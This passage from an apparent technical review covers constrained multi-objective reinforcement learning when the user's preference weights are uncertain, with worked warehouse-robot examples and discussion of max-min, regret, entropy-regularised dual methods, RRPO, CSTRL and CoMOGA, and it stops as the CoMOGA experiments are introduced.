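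Like a preference-conditioned policy, the resulting policy takes the weights as an input, but it also accounts for how they may change. Suppose the robot can do a job today or tomorrow, and the job is worth 10 but carries a bump penalty of 8. The multiplier on the penalty is 1.2 today and is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.4 tomorrow. The discount factor is 0.9. Doing the job today scores $10-8\times1.2=0.4$. Waiting scores $0.9\times(0.5\times0.4+0.5\times6.8)=3.24$ on average, so the robot should wait. A policy computed as if the multiplier would stay at 1.2 would do the job today, because waiting would then score only $0.9\times0.4=0.36$.

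This approach requires the agent to know how the weights change and what they currently are. If the agent sees only noisy or outdated weights, as in Bui and Huynh's experiments, it must infer the current ones. If it doesn't know $P(w'|w)$, the uncertainty is about transition probabilities instead of rewards, and Grand-Clément's easier results for uncertain rewards no longer apply.

### Averaging over the worst weights

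The CVaR of the value over preferences is a criterion between the average and the worst case. To compute it, an evaluator draws many weightings, runs the policy for each, and averages the lowest-scoring fraction of the results. This equals average utility when the fraction is 100 per cent and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. Lin and colleagues' correction applies CVaR to the cost weight, whereas this measure applies it to the value users receive.

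*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its method, MORL-FB, on the worst tenth of sampled weights. The method adapts reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent prepares for any reward function it might later receive. MORL-FB learns a compact code for reward functions and a policy that takes this code as input. At test time, it turns the user's weights into a code and needs no further training.

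In their main tests, on simulated robots with two to five objectives, MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best average utility and hypervolume on every task. It also beat each rival on more than half of 500 random weightings. When they trained the methods only on equal weights and on weightings that put everything on one objective, MORL-FB lost little performance, while the two strongest rivals got noticeably worse. This matters for the worst tenth, since a method that generalises badly is likely to do worst on weightings it hasn't trained on.

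However, policies can score the same on the worst tenth and still differ greatly elsewhere. Suppose multipliers from 0.3 to 1.5 are equally likely. A robot that always chooses the best policy for the current multiplier averages 4.78, and one that always runs C averages 4.10. Both average 3.56 on the worst tenth, because the lowest scores come from the highest multipliers, where C is the best policy. The average of the largest tenth of regrets does differ, at 0 for the first robot and 2.48 for the second. Chen and colleagues do something similar in their overall comparison, where they scale each score between those of a random policy and an expert trained for the same weights.

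### A small regret and a broken limit

None of these criteria includes the threshold, so they can pick a policy that violates the constraint. Suppose the warehouse owner believes the multiplier is between 0 and 0.4. A's worst score is 6.8, compared with 6.4 for B and 4.6 for C, so maximin picks A. A is also the best policy at every multiplier in the range, so its regret is zero and minimax regret picks it too. But A's expected cost is 8, which exceeds the threshold of 4.

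The range is wrong in this case, since only multipliers from 0.5 to 1 match the threshold. But minimax regret can also fail when the range includes some of the right multipliers. Suppose the owner's answers fit a multiplier of 0.55. The owner says no to both 0.9 and 0.6, which leaves a range from 0.3 to 0.6. A's largest regret is 0.4 and B's is 0.8, so minimax regret picks A again. If the robot can randomise, it runs A on two-thirds of shifts and B on the rest, with an expected cost of 6.7. The questions reduce the regret but cause a violation, because the robot would have chosen B with the original range.

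This happens because regret gives equal weight to a unit of value lost through caution and a unit lost through excess bumps, whereas a threshold rules out the excess altogether. Maximin does pick B in this example, because the highest weight in the range is a multiplier that matches the threshold. But it would pick A if the engineer counted bumps avoided instead of bumps incurred.

Boresta and colleagues found a similar effect in their clinic, which had no limit on overtime. When they described a clinic with high overtime to the agents, overtime received the largest average weight. The best schedule for the average weights had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The robust schedule had 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. It improved the worst-case weighted score by 4.37 per cent but was 3.18 per cent worse at the average weights. If the clinic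 had limited overtime to 10 minutes, the robust schedule would have exceeded the limit, although the schedule for the average weights would have met it. To prevent this, the optimisation has to include the limit as a separate constraint, as the methods in the next section do.

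## Combining worst-case weights with an explicit constraint

An engineer who knows the threshold but not the weights can limit the worst-case criterion to policies that respect the threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iJ_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K.$$

The uncertainty set $W$ covers only the weights of the task objectives, so a badly chosen $W$ can lower the reward but can't loosen the limits.

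### A linear programme

When the engineer knows the environment's dynamics, this problem is a linear programme. Its variables are the state–action frequencies $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If every weighting is possible, only the lowest return matters, so the programme maximises a number $t$ that no objective may fall below:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu\ge 0,\;t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ge t && \text{for every objective } i,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)\le d_k && \text{for every cost } k,\\ & \sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a) && \text{for every state } s'.\end{aligned}$$

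The last line makes the frequencies consistent with the starting distribution $p_0$ and the transition probabilities $P$. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ there.

Grand-Clément derives the version without cost limits. Each limit adds only one linear constraint, so the problem remains a linear programme, which has no duality gap when its optimum is finite. Therefore, for some least favourable weighting $w$ and set of multipliers $m$, the highest achievable value of the weighted sum of rewards minus the multipliers times the excess costs equals the best guaranteed reward.

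### Two tenants and one limit

Suppose the warehouse robot now works for two tenants, and deliveries for each tenant are a separate objective. The owner hasn't decided how much each tenant counts. The robot has three policies:

| Policy | Reward, first tenant | Reward, second tenant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Without a cost limit, the robot does best by running X on half of its shifts and Y on the other half. Each tenant then gets a reward of 5.5, at an expected cost of 4.5. With a limit of 4, the best mixture is 3/7 X, 3/7 Y and 1/7 Z. Each tenant then gets 37/7, or about 5.29, and the expected cost is exactly 4. The constraint lowers the worst-case reward by about 0.21.

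A simpler fix would be to keep mixing X and Y but use more Y, which has a lower cost. With one-third X and two-thirds Y, the cost is also 4, but the first tenant gets only 4.33. Including Z protects the first tenant much better, although no tenant would choose Z by itself.

The dual solution gives the first tenant a weight of 11/21, the second a weight of 10/21, and the cost a multiplier of 3/7. Each unit added to the cost limit therefore raises the guaranteed reward by 3/7 until the limit reaches 4.5, above which the constraint has no effect. At these values X, Y and Z tie, so, as in the earlier examples, a solver given the exact weights and multiplier may still return X alone, at a cost of 6.

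### Learning the weights and the multiplier together

Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, break such ties by adding a small reward for randomness. They maximise

$$\min_i J_i(\pi)+\beta H(\pi)$$

subject to the cost limits, where $H(\pi)$ is the discounted entropy of the policy's action choices and β sets its importance. For any fixed weights and multipliers, exactly one policy now scores highest. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run score, including future entropy.

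In the tenant example, if the choice between X, Y and Z is a single action at the start of a shift and β is 0.1, the optimal weight on the first tenant falls from 0.524 to 0.516, and the multiplier falls from 0.429 to 0.397. X and Y then each score 0.11 more than Z, so the robot is three times as likely to choose each of them as it is to choose Z, which is exactly the right mixture.

The entropy term lowers the worst-case return by at most $\beta\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\beta = 0.05$, this bound is about 7 units.

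The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Hold the weights and multipliers fixed and compute the best policy by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\sum_i w_ir_i(s,a)-\sum_k m_kc_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\beta\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(Q(s',a')/\beta\big).$$

2. Estimate this policy's return on each objective and its expected costs.
3. Update the weights and multipliers with a step size η:

$$w\leftarrow\text{Proj}\big(w-\eta\,J(\pi)\big),\qquad m_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;m_k+\eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k)\big).$$

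Proj finds the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The multiplier update is ordinary Lagrangian relaxation. The weight update subtracts the most from the objectives with the highest returns, so the others gain weight.

Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and a multiplier of zero. X scores 6, Y 5 and Z 4, so with β at 0.1 the robot runs X almost every time. The first tenant's return is then about 9, the second's is about 3, and the cost is about 6. With a step size of 0.02, the first tenant's weight falls to 0.44 and the multiplier rises to 0.04. X's lead over Y shrinks to 0.16, and the robot now runs Y on about 17 per cent of shifts.

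Step 3 works because computing the gradient of the dual problem requires only the current policy's returns and costs, as Park and colleagues prove. An earlier max-min method estimated the gradient by training several copies of the network with randomly perturbed weights, which is slower and less exact.

### What the convergence proof covers

For finite states and actions, Park and colleagues bound the distance between the current weights and multipliers, $z_k$, and the optimal ones, $z^*$:

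$$\|z_k-z^*\|\le\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\Big)^{k}\|z_0-z^*\|+\frac{B\,\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\sum_j\Big(\frac{R_j}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

Here λ is the smallest curvature of the dual objective, $R_j$ is the largest size of reward or cost signal $j$, ε bounds the error in $Q$ after step 1, and $B$ is a constant. The error shrinks geometrically to a floor that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves step 1. The policy converges too, but only because the entropy term makes it vary smoothly with the weights and multipliers.

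The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin. It also assumes that in some state the available actions affect the signals in enough independent ways, which requires more actions than signals. The team's traffic experiment has four actions and 17 signals, so it can't satisfy this second condition. Without that condition, the team proves the weaker result that the dual objective, evaluated at the average of the weights and multipliers so far, converges to its optimum at a rate proportional to $1/k$, provided the errors in step 1 shrink fast enough.

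The theorem also prescribes a step size of $1/\alpha$, which can be tiny. With four signals no larger than 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and β at 0.05, it is about $10^{-8}$. The larger experiments started with step sizes between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. The proof is best read as explaining why the updates push in the right direction, and evidence that the method works in practice has to come from the experiments.

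### Tests on small problems

The team first generated small random decision problems and compared the algorithm's result with the exact answer from the linear programme. After 3,000 iterations, the average error in the optimal value was 0.004. Switching off the multiplier update raised it to 0.325, fixing the weights at equal values raised it to 0.657, and doing both raised it to 1.008. Only the 0.004 measures the algorithm's accuracy, because the three altered versions solve different problems. Their errors mainly show that both the limit and the worst-case criterion mattered in these tests.

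The choice of β had a modest effect on the error, which was 0.061 at β = 0.1, 0.004 at β = 0.03, and 0.021 at β = 0.001. A large β distorts the problem, while a small one slows convergence.

### Tests on larger problems

Three larger tests used neural networks. In the first, the agent heats and cools 23 zones of a commercial building. The objectives are comfort on the bottom, middle and top floors, with a limit on energy use. In the second, a four-legged robot is trained to move quickly along two axes, one of which has extra friction, with a limit on control effort. The third is a road junction with 16 lanes, where each lane's waiting time is an objective and carbon dioxide emissions are limited.

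The table gives the average cost and the return of the worst objective over five training runs. "Average" methods maximise the mean of the objectives, and "worst-case" methods maximise the lowest one.

| Method | Building: cost (limit 180) | Building: worst return | Robot: cost (limit 50) | Robot: worst return | Traffic: cost (limit 70,000) | Traffic: worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 227.8 | 433.9 | 146.5 | 48.2 | 82,698 | −27,523 |
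| Average, no limit | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average, with limit | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Worst-case, no limit (perturbed weights) | 202.1 | 653.6 | 111.7 | 92.7 | 73,162 | −21,527 |
| Worst-case, no limit (two-player game) | 276.9 | 664.3 | 620.7 | 101.3 | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Worst-case, with limit (Park and colleagues) | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | −25,229 |

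Only the two methods with a limit stayed within it. Of the two, the worst-case method had the higher worst return, by 3 per cent in the building and 11 per cent for the robot, and its waiting time in the worst lane was 9 per cent shorter. The two-player game had the best worst return on every task but far exceeded the limits. Compared with it, the worst-case method's worst return was 4 per cent lower in the building and 9 per cent lower for the robot, and its waiting time in the worst lane was 28 per cent longer.

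Learning the weights had a fairly small benefit in the building. Fixing them at equal values left the cost almost unchanged, at 178.1, and lowered the worst return from 639.8 to 626.7. Switching off the multiplier update instead raised the cost to 200.7.

The robot's cost of 28.3 is oddly far below the limit of 50. At an exact solution, a cost below the limit means that the multiplier is zero and the limit has no effect on the policy. But both worst-case methods without a limit had costs above 100, so the limit should have affected the policy. With a tighter limit of 40, the cost rose to 36.5 and the worst return rose slightly, to 92.9. Training had probably not reached the exact solution in at least one of these tests.

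Safety also depended on β. In the building, raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the cost to 152.6 and the worst return to 625.6. Lowering it to 0.01 gave a cost of 269.8, 50 per cent over the limit, and a worst return of only 563.6. So an engineer has to check the finished policy's cost, because including the constraint in the formulation doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it. In two of the tests, the average cost was only about 1 per cent below the limit, so single runs may have exceeded it.

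### When the environment is uncertain too

The linear programme relies on known transition probabilities. If these are uncertain, a policy no longer has a single set of state–action frequencies, and the worst environment for its reward may differ from the worst for its constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a duality gap can then appear even with a single objective.

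Their example has two places, which we can call a base and an outpost. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base, and a separate signal of 1 for each step at the outpost. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted total of the second signal must reach a minimum. From the base, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the outpost, it always returns at the next step. More frequent success lowers the reward but helps meet the constraint, so the worst-case probability is 0.75 for the reward and 0.25 for the constraint.

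| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case outpost total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The paper sets the minimum at 1, which no policy can reach because the highest worst-case total is 2/9, but the argument still holds for attainable values. If the minimum is 0.1, the best policy tries to leave 42 per cent of the time and earns 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, a gap of about 0.03. At the optimal multiplier, about 2.45, never leaving and always trying to leave both score 1.755, while the policy that solves the problem scores 1.727, and no multiplier selects that policy.

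The gap depends on how the agent may randomise. Suppose it makes one random choice at the start, either to always try to leave (with probability 0.45) or to never try. Its worst-case reward is then 1.755 and its worst-case outpost total is 0.1. In a known environment, a policy that randomises at every step could reproduce this mixture. Here, such a policy would have to try with probability 0.37 to match the mixture's worst-case reward and 0.42 to match its worst-case outpost total, so it can't match both.

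Another team proved in 2024 that strong duality is restored if the agent can draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the standard problem. Random selection may still be reasonable for a robot that can switch policies between shifts, but less so where each run has to be defensible by itself. They also point out that multiplier methods may still converge when there is a duality gap, although the gap removes the usual reason to expect convergence.

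### Changing the policy without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without multipliers, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). It maximises a reward target $d_0$, subject to the policy's worst-case reward reaching $d_0$ and every other worst-case value reaching its own minimum. At each iteration, it estimates all the worst-case values and does one of three things:

- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance δ, it changes the policy to improve that constraint.
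- If the constraints are fine but the reward is more than δ below the target, it changes the policy to improve the reward.
- If everything is within δ, it saves the policy and resets the target to the policy's reward.

(As published, the third step doesn't change the policy, so an implementation needs a further reward update there to avoid repeating the same step.) Each improvement step makes an action more likely according to its estimated worst-case value $Q_i$ for whichever signal needs attention:

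$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

In the example, RRPO could settle at a probability of 0.42 because its solution doesn't have to maximize a weighted sum. Its predecessor, CRPO, also alternates between improving the reward and repairing constraints, but it doesn't keep track of the best permitted policy it has found.

The guarantee is approximate: after $T$ iterations, both the loss of reward and the possible constraint violation are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest difference between any two transition models in the uncertainty set. Longer training doesn't remove the second term, so the guarantee is weakest when the environment is most uncertain. The first version of the proof left out this term, and public reviewers found the mistake. The theorem also assumes accurate worst-case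 value estimates and policies that keep visiting every state. A 2025 method by Kitamura and others converges to the exact optimum, but needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of it. RRPO needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations to reach its less accurate result.

The experiments are small, with three random seeds. In a grid world, the agent could take a short path near hazards or a longer, safer one. It trained on a floor where every move worked as intended and was tested on a slippery one. RRPO learned the longer path, while ordinary CRPO learned the short one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without going too fast, both methods reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less when gravity was 20 per cent stronger.

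Those two comparisons show the value of planning for the worst environment, which ordinary CRPO doesn't do, but they don't show that avoiding multipliers helps. A simulated running robot with an energy limit provides a better test of that. RRPO earned more reward than a robust multiplier method while staying within the limit. A robust method with no constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the limit. This is only one task, so it's weak evidence that avoiding multipliers helps in general.

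None of these tests involved uncertain preferences, but the extension looks simple because $d_0$ plays the same role as $t$ in the linear programme. Requiring the worst-case return of every objective to reach $d_0$ would protect against all weightings and all environments in the set at once.

### Is every weighting possible?

The methods so far allow for an owner who cares only about the first tenant as readily as for one who weighs both equally. If the engineer knows more about the owner's preferences, a smaller uncertainty set $W$ usually gives better results. If $W$ is a polytope, the linear programme needs one condition for each corner of $W$ instead of one for each objective.

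Suppose the owner's answers show that the first tenant's weight is between 0.6 and 0.8. With a cost limit of 4, the best policy is now 3/5 X and 2/5 Z, with rewards of 7 and 3.4. It scores 5.56 at a weight of 0.6 and 6.28 at 0.8, whereas the mixture that protects against every weighting always scores 5.29. If the answers were misleading and only the second tenant matters, the score falls to 3.4. But the expected cost is 4 in every case, so the engineer can choose the set of weights by comparing possible gains and losses in reward, without widening it for safety.

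Full protection sometimes lowers the score only slightly. If the owner turns out to weigh the tenants equally, the best permitted policy would have scored 5.33, which is 0.05 more than the fully protected mixture.

Using the whole set of weightings also makes the result depend on units. If the engineer counts each of the first tenant's parcels as two, maximising the lower reward gives about 21 per cent X and 79 per cent Y. In the original units, the first tenant's reward drops from 5.29 to 3.47 and the second's rises to 6.95, although nothing about the tenants has changed. If the set were based on the owner's actual trade-offs, the engineer would convert the weights along with the units and get the same policy as before.

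Park and colleagues therefore describe their method as one for objectives of the same kind. It suits the building and the junction, where each objective belongs to a different group of people and the aim is to protect whichever group fares worst. An engineer might want this fairness rule even with perfect information. For one user with unknown tastes, the same rule assumes that the user might care only about the objective the agent serves worst. A few comparisons would often rule that out. Their algorithm could use a smaller set of weights by projecting onto it in step 3, but their experiments cover only the full set.

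All of this takes the threshold as given. Park and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one is hard outside simple problems, and that finding it by trial and error may be dangerous. They suggest inferring it from expert demonstrations, but an error in the inference could again lead the agent to break the limit the user had in mind.

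## Keeping the constraint whatever the weights turn out to be

The max-min methods in the previous section produce one compromise policy for all possible weights. If each user can have their own policy, the engineer can instead find the best permitted policy for every weighting and choose among them once the weights are known. All of these policies satisfy the constraint, so a wrong weight lowers the reward but doesn't violate the constraint.

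### Why filtering the ordinary front fails

As noted earlier, computing the ordinary Pareto front and then deleting the unsafe policies fails, and it can lose most of the useful choices. Suppose the robot with two tenants has a cost limit of 4. Policy X gives the tenants 9 and 3 at a cost of 6, Y gives them 2 and 8 at a cost of 3, and Z gives them 4 each at a cost of 1.

Without the limit, the Pareto front consists of X, Y and their mixtures. Z isn't on it, because it is dominated by an even mixture of X and Y, which gives each tenant 5.5. Deleting the mixtures that cost more than 4 leaves only those that run X on at most a third of shifts, so the first tenant gets at most 4.33.

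But the robot can also run X on three-fifths of shifts and Z on the rest. This mix costs exactly 4 and gives the tenants 7 and 3.4. It isn't on the ordinary front, because running X on three-quarters of shifts and Y on the rest gives them 7.25 and 4.25. But that second mix costs 5.25, so the owner can't use it.

Li and colleagues therefore compare safe policies only with each other. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other safe policy dominates it. The table shows which safe Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted sum.

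| First tenant's weight | Policy | First tenant's reward | Second tenant's reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Y | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.42 to 0.52 | 1/3 X, 2/3 Y | 4.33 | 6.33 | 4 |
| Above 0.52 | 3/5 X, 2/5 Z | 7 | 3.4 | 4 |

If the owner's true weight on the first tenant is 0.7 and the engineer enters 0.3, the robot runs Y. Under the owner's weights, Y scores 3.8 instead of 5.92, but its cost is 3, which is still within the limit.

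The loss is also easy to bound. Let $\pi_w$ be the best permitted policy for the true weights $w$, and $\pi_{\hat w}$ the best permitted policy for the weights $\hat w$ that the engineer enters. Since $\pi_{\hat w}$ scores at least as well as $\pi_w$ under $\hat w$,

$$J_w(\pi_w)-J_w(\pi_{\hat w})\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i-\hat w_i|\;\big|J_i(\pi_w)-J_i(\pi_{\hat w})\big|.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 3.84 and the actual loss is 2.12. A small error in the weights can only cause a small loss. By contrast, lowering the cost weight from 0.34 to 0.33 in an earlier example doubled the robot's expected cost.

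### Choosing a point on the safe front

A weighted sum picks out only the corners of the safe front in the table. Between the corners, it gives ties. Li and colleagues instead choose the safe policy that minimises

$$\tau\,\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,\big(J_i^{*}+\iota-J_i(\pi)\big)}{\tau}\right),$$

which is the smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. Here $J_i^{*}$ is the highest return on objective $i$ that any safe policy can achieve, so $J_i^{*}-J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's shortfall on that objective. The constant ι is small and positive. The parameter τ controls the smoothing. As it approaches zero, the expression approaches the largest weighted shortfall. With a positive τ, an improvement in any objective with positive weight lowers the score, so a dominated policy can't win.

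For the two tenants, the best safe returns are 7 and 8. With equal weights, a τ close to zero and a negligible ι, the robot picks a mixture that gives them 4.81 and 5.81, so each is 2.19 short of their best. Raising the first tenant's weight to 0.7 changes the returns to 5.66 and 4.87. A weighted sum with the same weights would give 7 and 3.4, so an engineer who estimated the weights for a weighted sum can't simply reuse them here.

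Li and colleagues prove that strictly positive weights reach every point on the safe front and nothing else.

### Staying safe while learning

Finding these policies without breaking the limit during learning is harder. Li and colleagues' algorithm for a known preference, Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning (CSTRL), starts with the rewards, costs and dynamics unknown. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and episodes of $H$ steps. In each episode, it runs a main policy once, plus one auxiliary policy per objective to estimate $J_i^{*}$.

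For every state and action, the algorithm keeps an average of the observed rewards and costs, with an error margin that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. It then repeats these steps:

1. Add the margins to the reward estimates, and shift the policy towards actions with high optimistic rewards. This encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about.
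2. Move to the nearest policy that might be safe, judged by the lowest plausible costs. Using low costs here avoids ruling out a good policy too early.
3. Calculate the highest plausible cost of this candidate, $C^{+}$, using the least favourable dynamics that fit the data. If $C^{+}$ is above the threshold $d$, run a known safe policy instead with probability ψ.
4. Put more emphasis on the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls.

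With a single limit, and a known safe policy whose cost is $c^{\dagger}$, the probability in step 3 is

$$\psi=\frac{C^{+}-d}{C^{+}-c^{\dagger}}.$$

The expected cost is then at most $(1-\psi)\,C^{+}+\psi\,c^{\dagger}=d$. When there are several limits, the algorithm uses the largest ψ that any of them requires. If step 2 finds no policy that might be safe, the algorithm runs the known safe policy.

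The table shows the effect for the original warehouse robot, with policies B (reward 8, cost 4) and C (reward 5, cost 1) and a threshold of 4. B is the candidate and C is the known safe policy. The example assumes that a shift has ten steps that cost at most 1 each, and it uses Li and colleagues' margin for two objectives, 20 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence. The bounds would be higher if they included uncertainty about the dynamics.

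| Visits to each state and action on B's route | Upper bound on B's cost | Chance of running C | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 52% | 2.44 | 6.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 25% | 3.24 | 7.24 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 13% | 3.60 | 7.60 |

The robot gets less reward because it is uncertain about B's true cost. That cost is exactly 4, so the robot could have run B every time.

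However, the high-probability guarantee that every policy meets the limits during learning averages over the random choice in step 3, which the algorithm makes once per episode. In the first episode, the candidate picks actions at random. The robot in the example therefore runs C with probability two-thirds and otherwise spends a whole shift acting at random, which could incur a cost as high as 10. The expected cost is within the limit before the choice is made, but it may exceed the limit once the choice is to act at random. The guarantee is therefore not enough where each run has to be safe by itself.

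At the end, the algorithm averages the state–action frequencies of all the main policies it ran and returns the single policy with those average frequencies. Each set of frequencies meets the limits, and the limits are linear, so the average meets them too. This avoids ending on an unsafe policy, which can happen when a multiplier keeps changing. As published, the averaging uses the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. An implementation would have to estimate them or instead pick one of the past policies at random, which gives the same expected rewards and costs as the averaged policy.

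### How fast CSTRL learns

After $T$ episodes, the returned policy's score is within

$$\tilde O\!\left((1+\phi H)\,H^{2}|S|^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}\right),\qquad \phi=\max_k\frac{D^{2}}{(d_k-c_k^{\dagger})^{2}}$$

of the best safe policy's, apart from terms that shrink faster, like $1/T$. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $D$ is $H$ if the limits apply to whole episodes and 1 if each applies to a single step. The score is the smooth Tchebycheff score for the weights entered, so the guarantee concerns the particular point on the safe front that those weights select.

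The safety requirement increases the number of episodes needed through the factor φ. This factor grows as the margin by which the known safe policy meets the limits shrinks, so a policy that only just meets them is little help. If C's cost were 2.5 instead of 1, its margin would be half as large and φ would quadruple. Where φ dominates, the robot would then need up to 16 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

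### Exploring before the weights are known

CSTRL has to explore again whenever the weights change. The preference-free version, PF-CSTRL, separates exploring from planning. While exploring, it rewards the agent for visiting the states and actions with the largest error margins, and it uses the same steps as CSTRL to stay safe. Once someone supplies the weights, it computes a policy from the stored data.

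The planned policies also fall back on the safe policy when their highest plausible cost is over the limit. If a user's weights favour a part of the warehouse that the robot has barely explored, the robot relies more on the safe policy and that user gets less reward.

After $T$ exploration episodes and $K$ planning iterations, the gap is of order

$$\phi H^{4}|S|^{2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}+\frac{H}{\sqrt K},$$

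again apart from faster-shrinking terms. The first term is larger than CSTRL's by a factor of about $H\sqrt{|S|}$. With 10 steps and 20 states that is 45, which means about 2,000 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. CSTRL runs three policies per episode when there are two objectives, so on these bounds, exploring once pays off only after nearly 700 different weightings. Such bounds are usually loose, and the real break-even point could be far lower. PF-CSTRL is also the only one of the two that works when the weights arrive after exploration has to stop.

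### When no safe policy is known

Requiring a known safe policy is often realistic. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits and puts avoiding collisions first.

If the engineer has such a policy but doesn't know its costs, the agent first runs it repeatedly until the average cost is clearly below every limit, then uses a cautious upper estimate of the costs. For the robot with ten steps per shift and a margin of 3, this phase takes at most about 1,200 of the 10,000 episodes. The cautious estimate reduces the estimated margin by at most half, so φ at most quadruples.

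If the engineer has no safe policy, the agent has to find one by trial and error. One learning algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce a weighted average of the excess costs, while another shifts weight towards the costs with the largest excess. Both stop when the accumulated costs are far enough below every limit. The safe policy is then to choose at random among the policies tried so far.

The constant that bounds the total violation may be enormous. This phase needs on the order of $(H^{4}|S|^{2}|A|+KD^{2})/\varrho^{2}$ episodes, where $K$ here is the number of limits and $\varrho$ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve. Even for the small problem above, this is 1.8 million episodes before constants and logarithms. A slow, cautious controller written by hand is therefore very useful.

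Li and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, and its tables of visit counts wouldn't work for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Two other methods use neural networks but lack the guarantee that covers every policy.

### Making every objective improve

Kim and colleagues train a preference-conditioned policy with an algorithm called Constrained Multi-Objective Gradient Aggregator (CoMOGA), which carries no multipliers from one update to the next. Multipliers are awkward to use with such a policy because the right multiplier depends on the weights. To adapt existing multi-objective algorithms for comparison, they had to train a separate network that outputs a multiplier for each weighting. Errors in that network can cause the policy to break the limit.

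It also deals with conflicts between the objectives' gradients, the directions in which they push the policy. In a weighted sum, an objective with a large gradient can dominate an update and make another objective worse. CoMOGA prevents this by turning the objectives into constraints on the update. It looks for the smallest step Δ that gives each objective its share of improvement and respects every cost limit:

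$$\min_{\Delta}\ \Delta^{\top}F\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}\Delta\ge w_i e_i,\qquad J_{C_k}+b_k^{\top}\Delta\le d_k.$$

Here $g_i$ and $b_k$ are the gradients of the objectives and costs, and the matrix $F$ measures how much a step changes the policy's behaviour. The number $e_i$ is the most that objective $i$ could gain from a step of the maximum allowed size. If the solution exceeds that size, CoMOGA shortens it.

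Suppose the warehouse robot has only two parameters. The gradient for deliveries is (10, 0), the gradient for quietness is (−0.6, 0.8), both weights are 0.5, and the maximum step is 1. A step along the weighted sum of the gradients achieves 99.6 per cent of the largest possible gain in deliveries, but it reduces quietness by 53 per cent of what the best step for quietness would gain. CoMOGA's step achieves 45 per cent of the largest possible gain in each.

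If the current policy already breaks a limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and takes a recovery step that only reduces costs. If the limits and the required improvements are incompatible, it leaves the policy unchanged. The conditions use a linear approximation, so a step that satisfies them may still go slightly over the limit, and a later recovery step has to correct it.

The algorithm repeats this for several sampled weightings, then trains the preference-conditioned policy to imitate all the improved policies. This imitation step includes no cost limit, so imitation errors could also cause violations.

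For small problems with finitely many states, Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version of CoMOGA converges to a safe Pareto-optimal policy. In a second version, which allows a small slack in the limits, the loss of reward and the possible violation both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. But the updates determine the weighting for which the policy is optimal, and Kim and colleagues don't prove that this weighting matches the user's. Li and colleagues, by contrast, also prove where on the safe front their policy lies.

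### Tests of CoMOGA

Kim and colleagues ran experiments on six constrained tasks, using five random seeds. In two, a two-legged or four-legged robot had to follow speed commands and save energy, with limits on its balance, height and foot timing. In the other four, one or two robots had to reach goals and avoid hazards.

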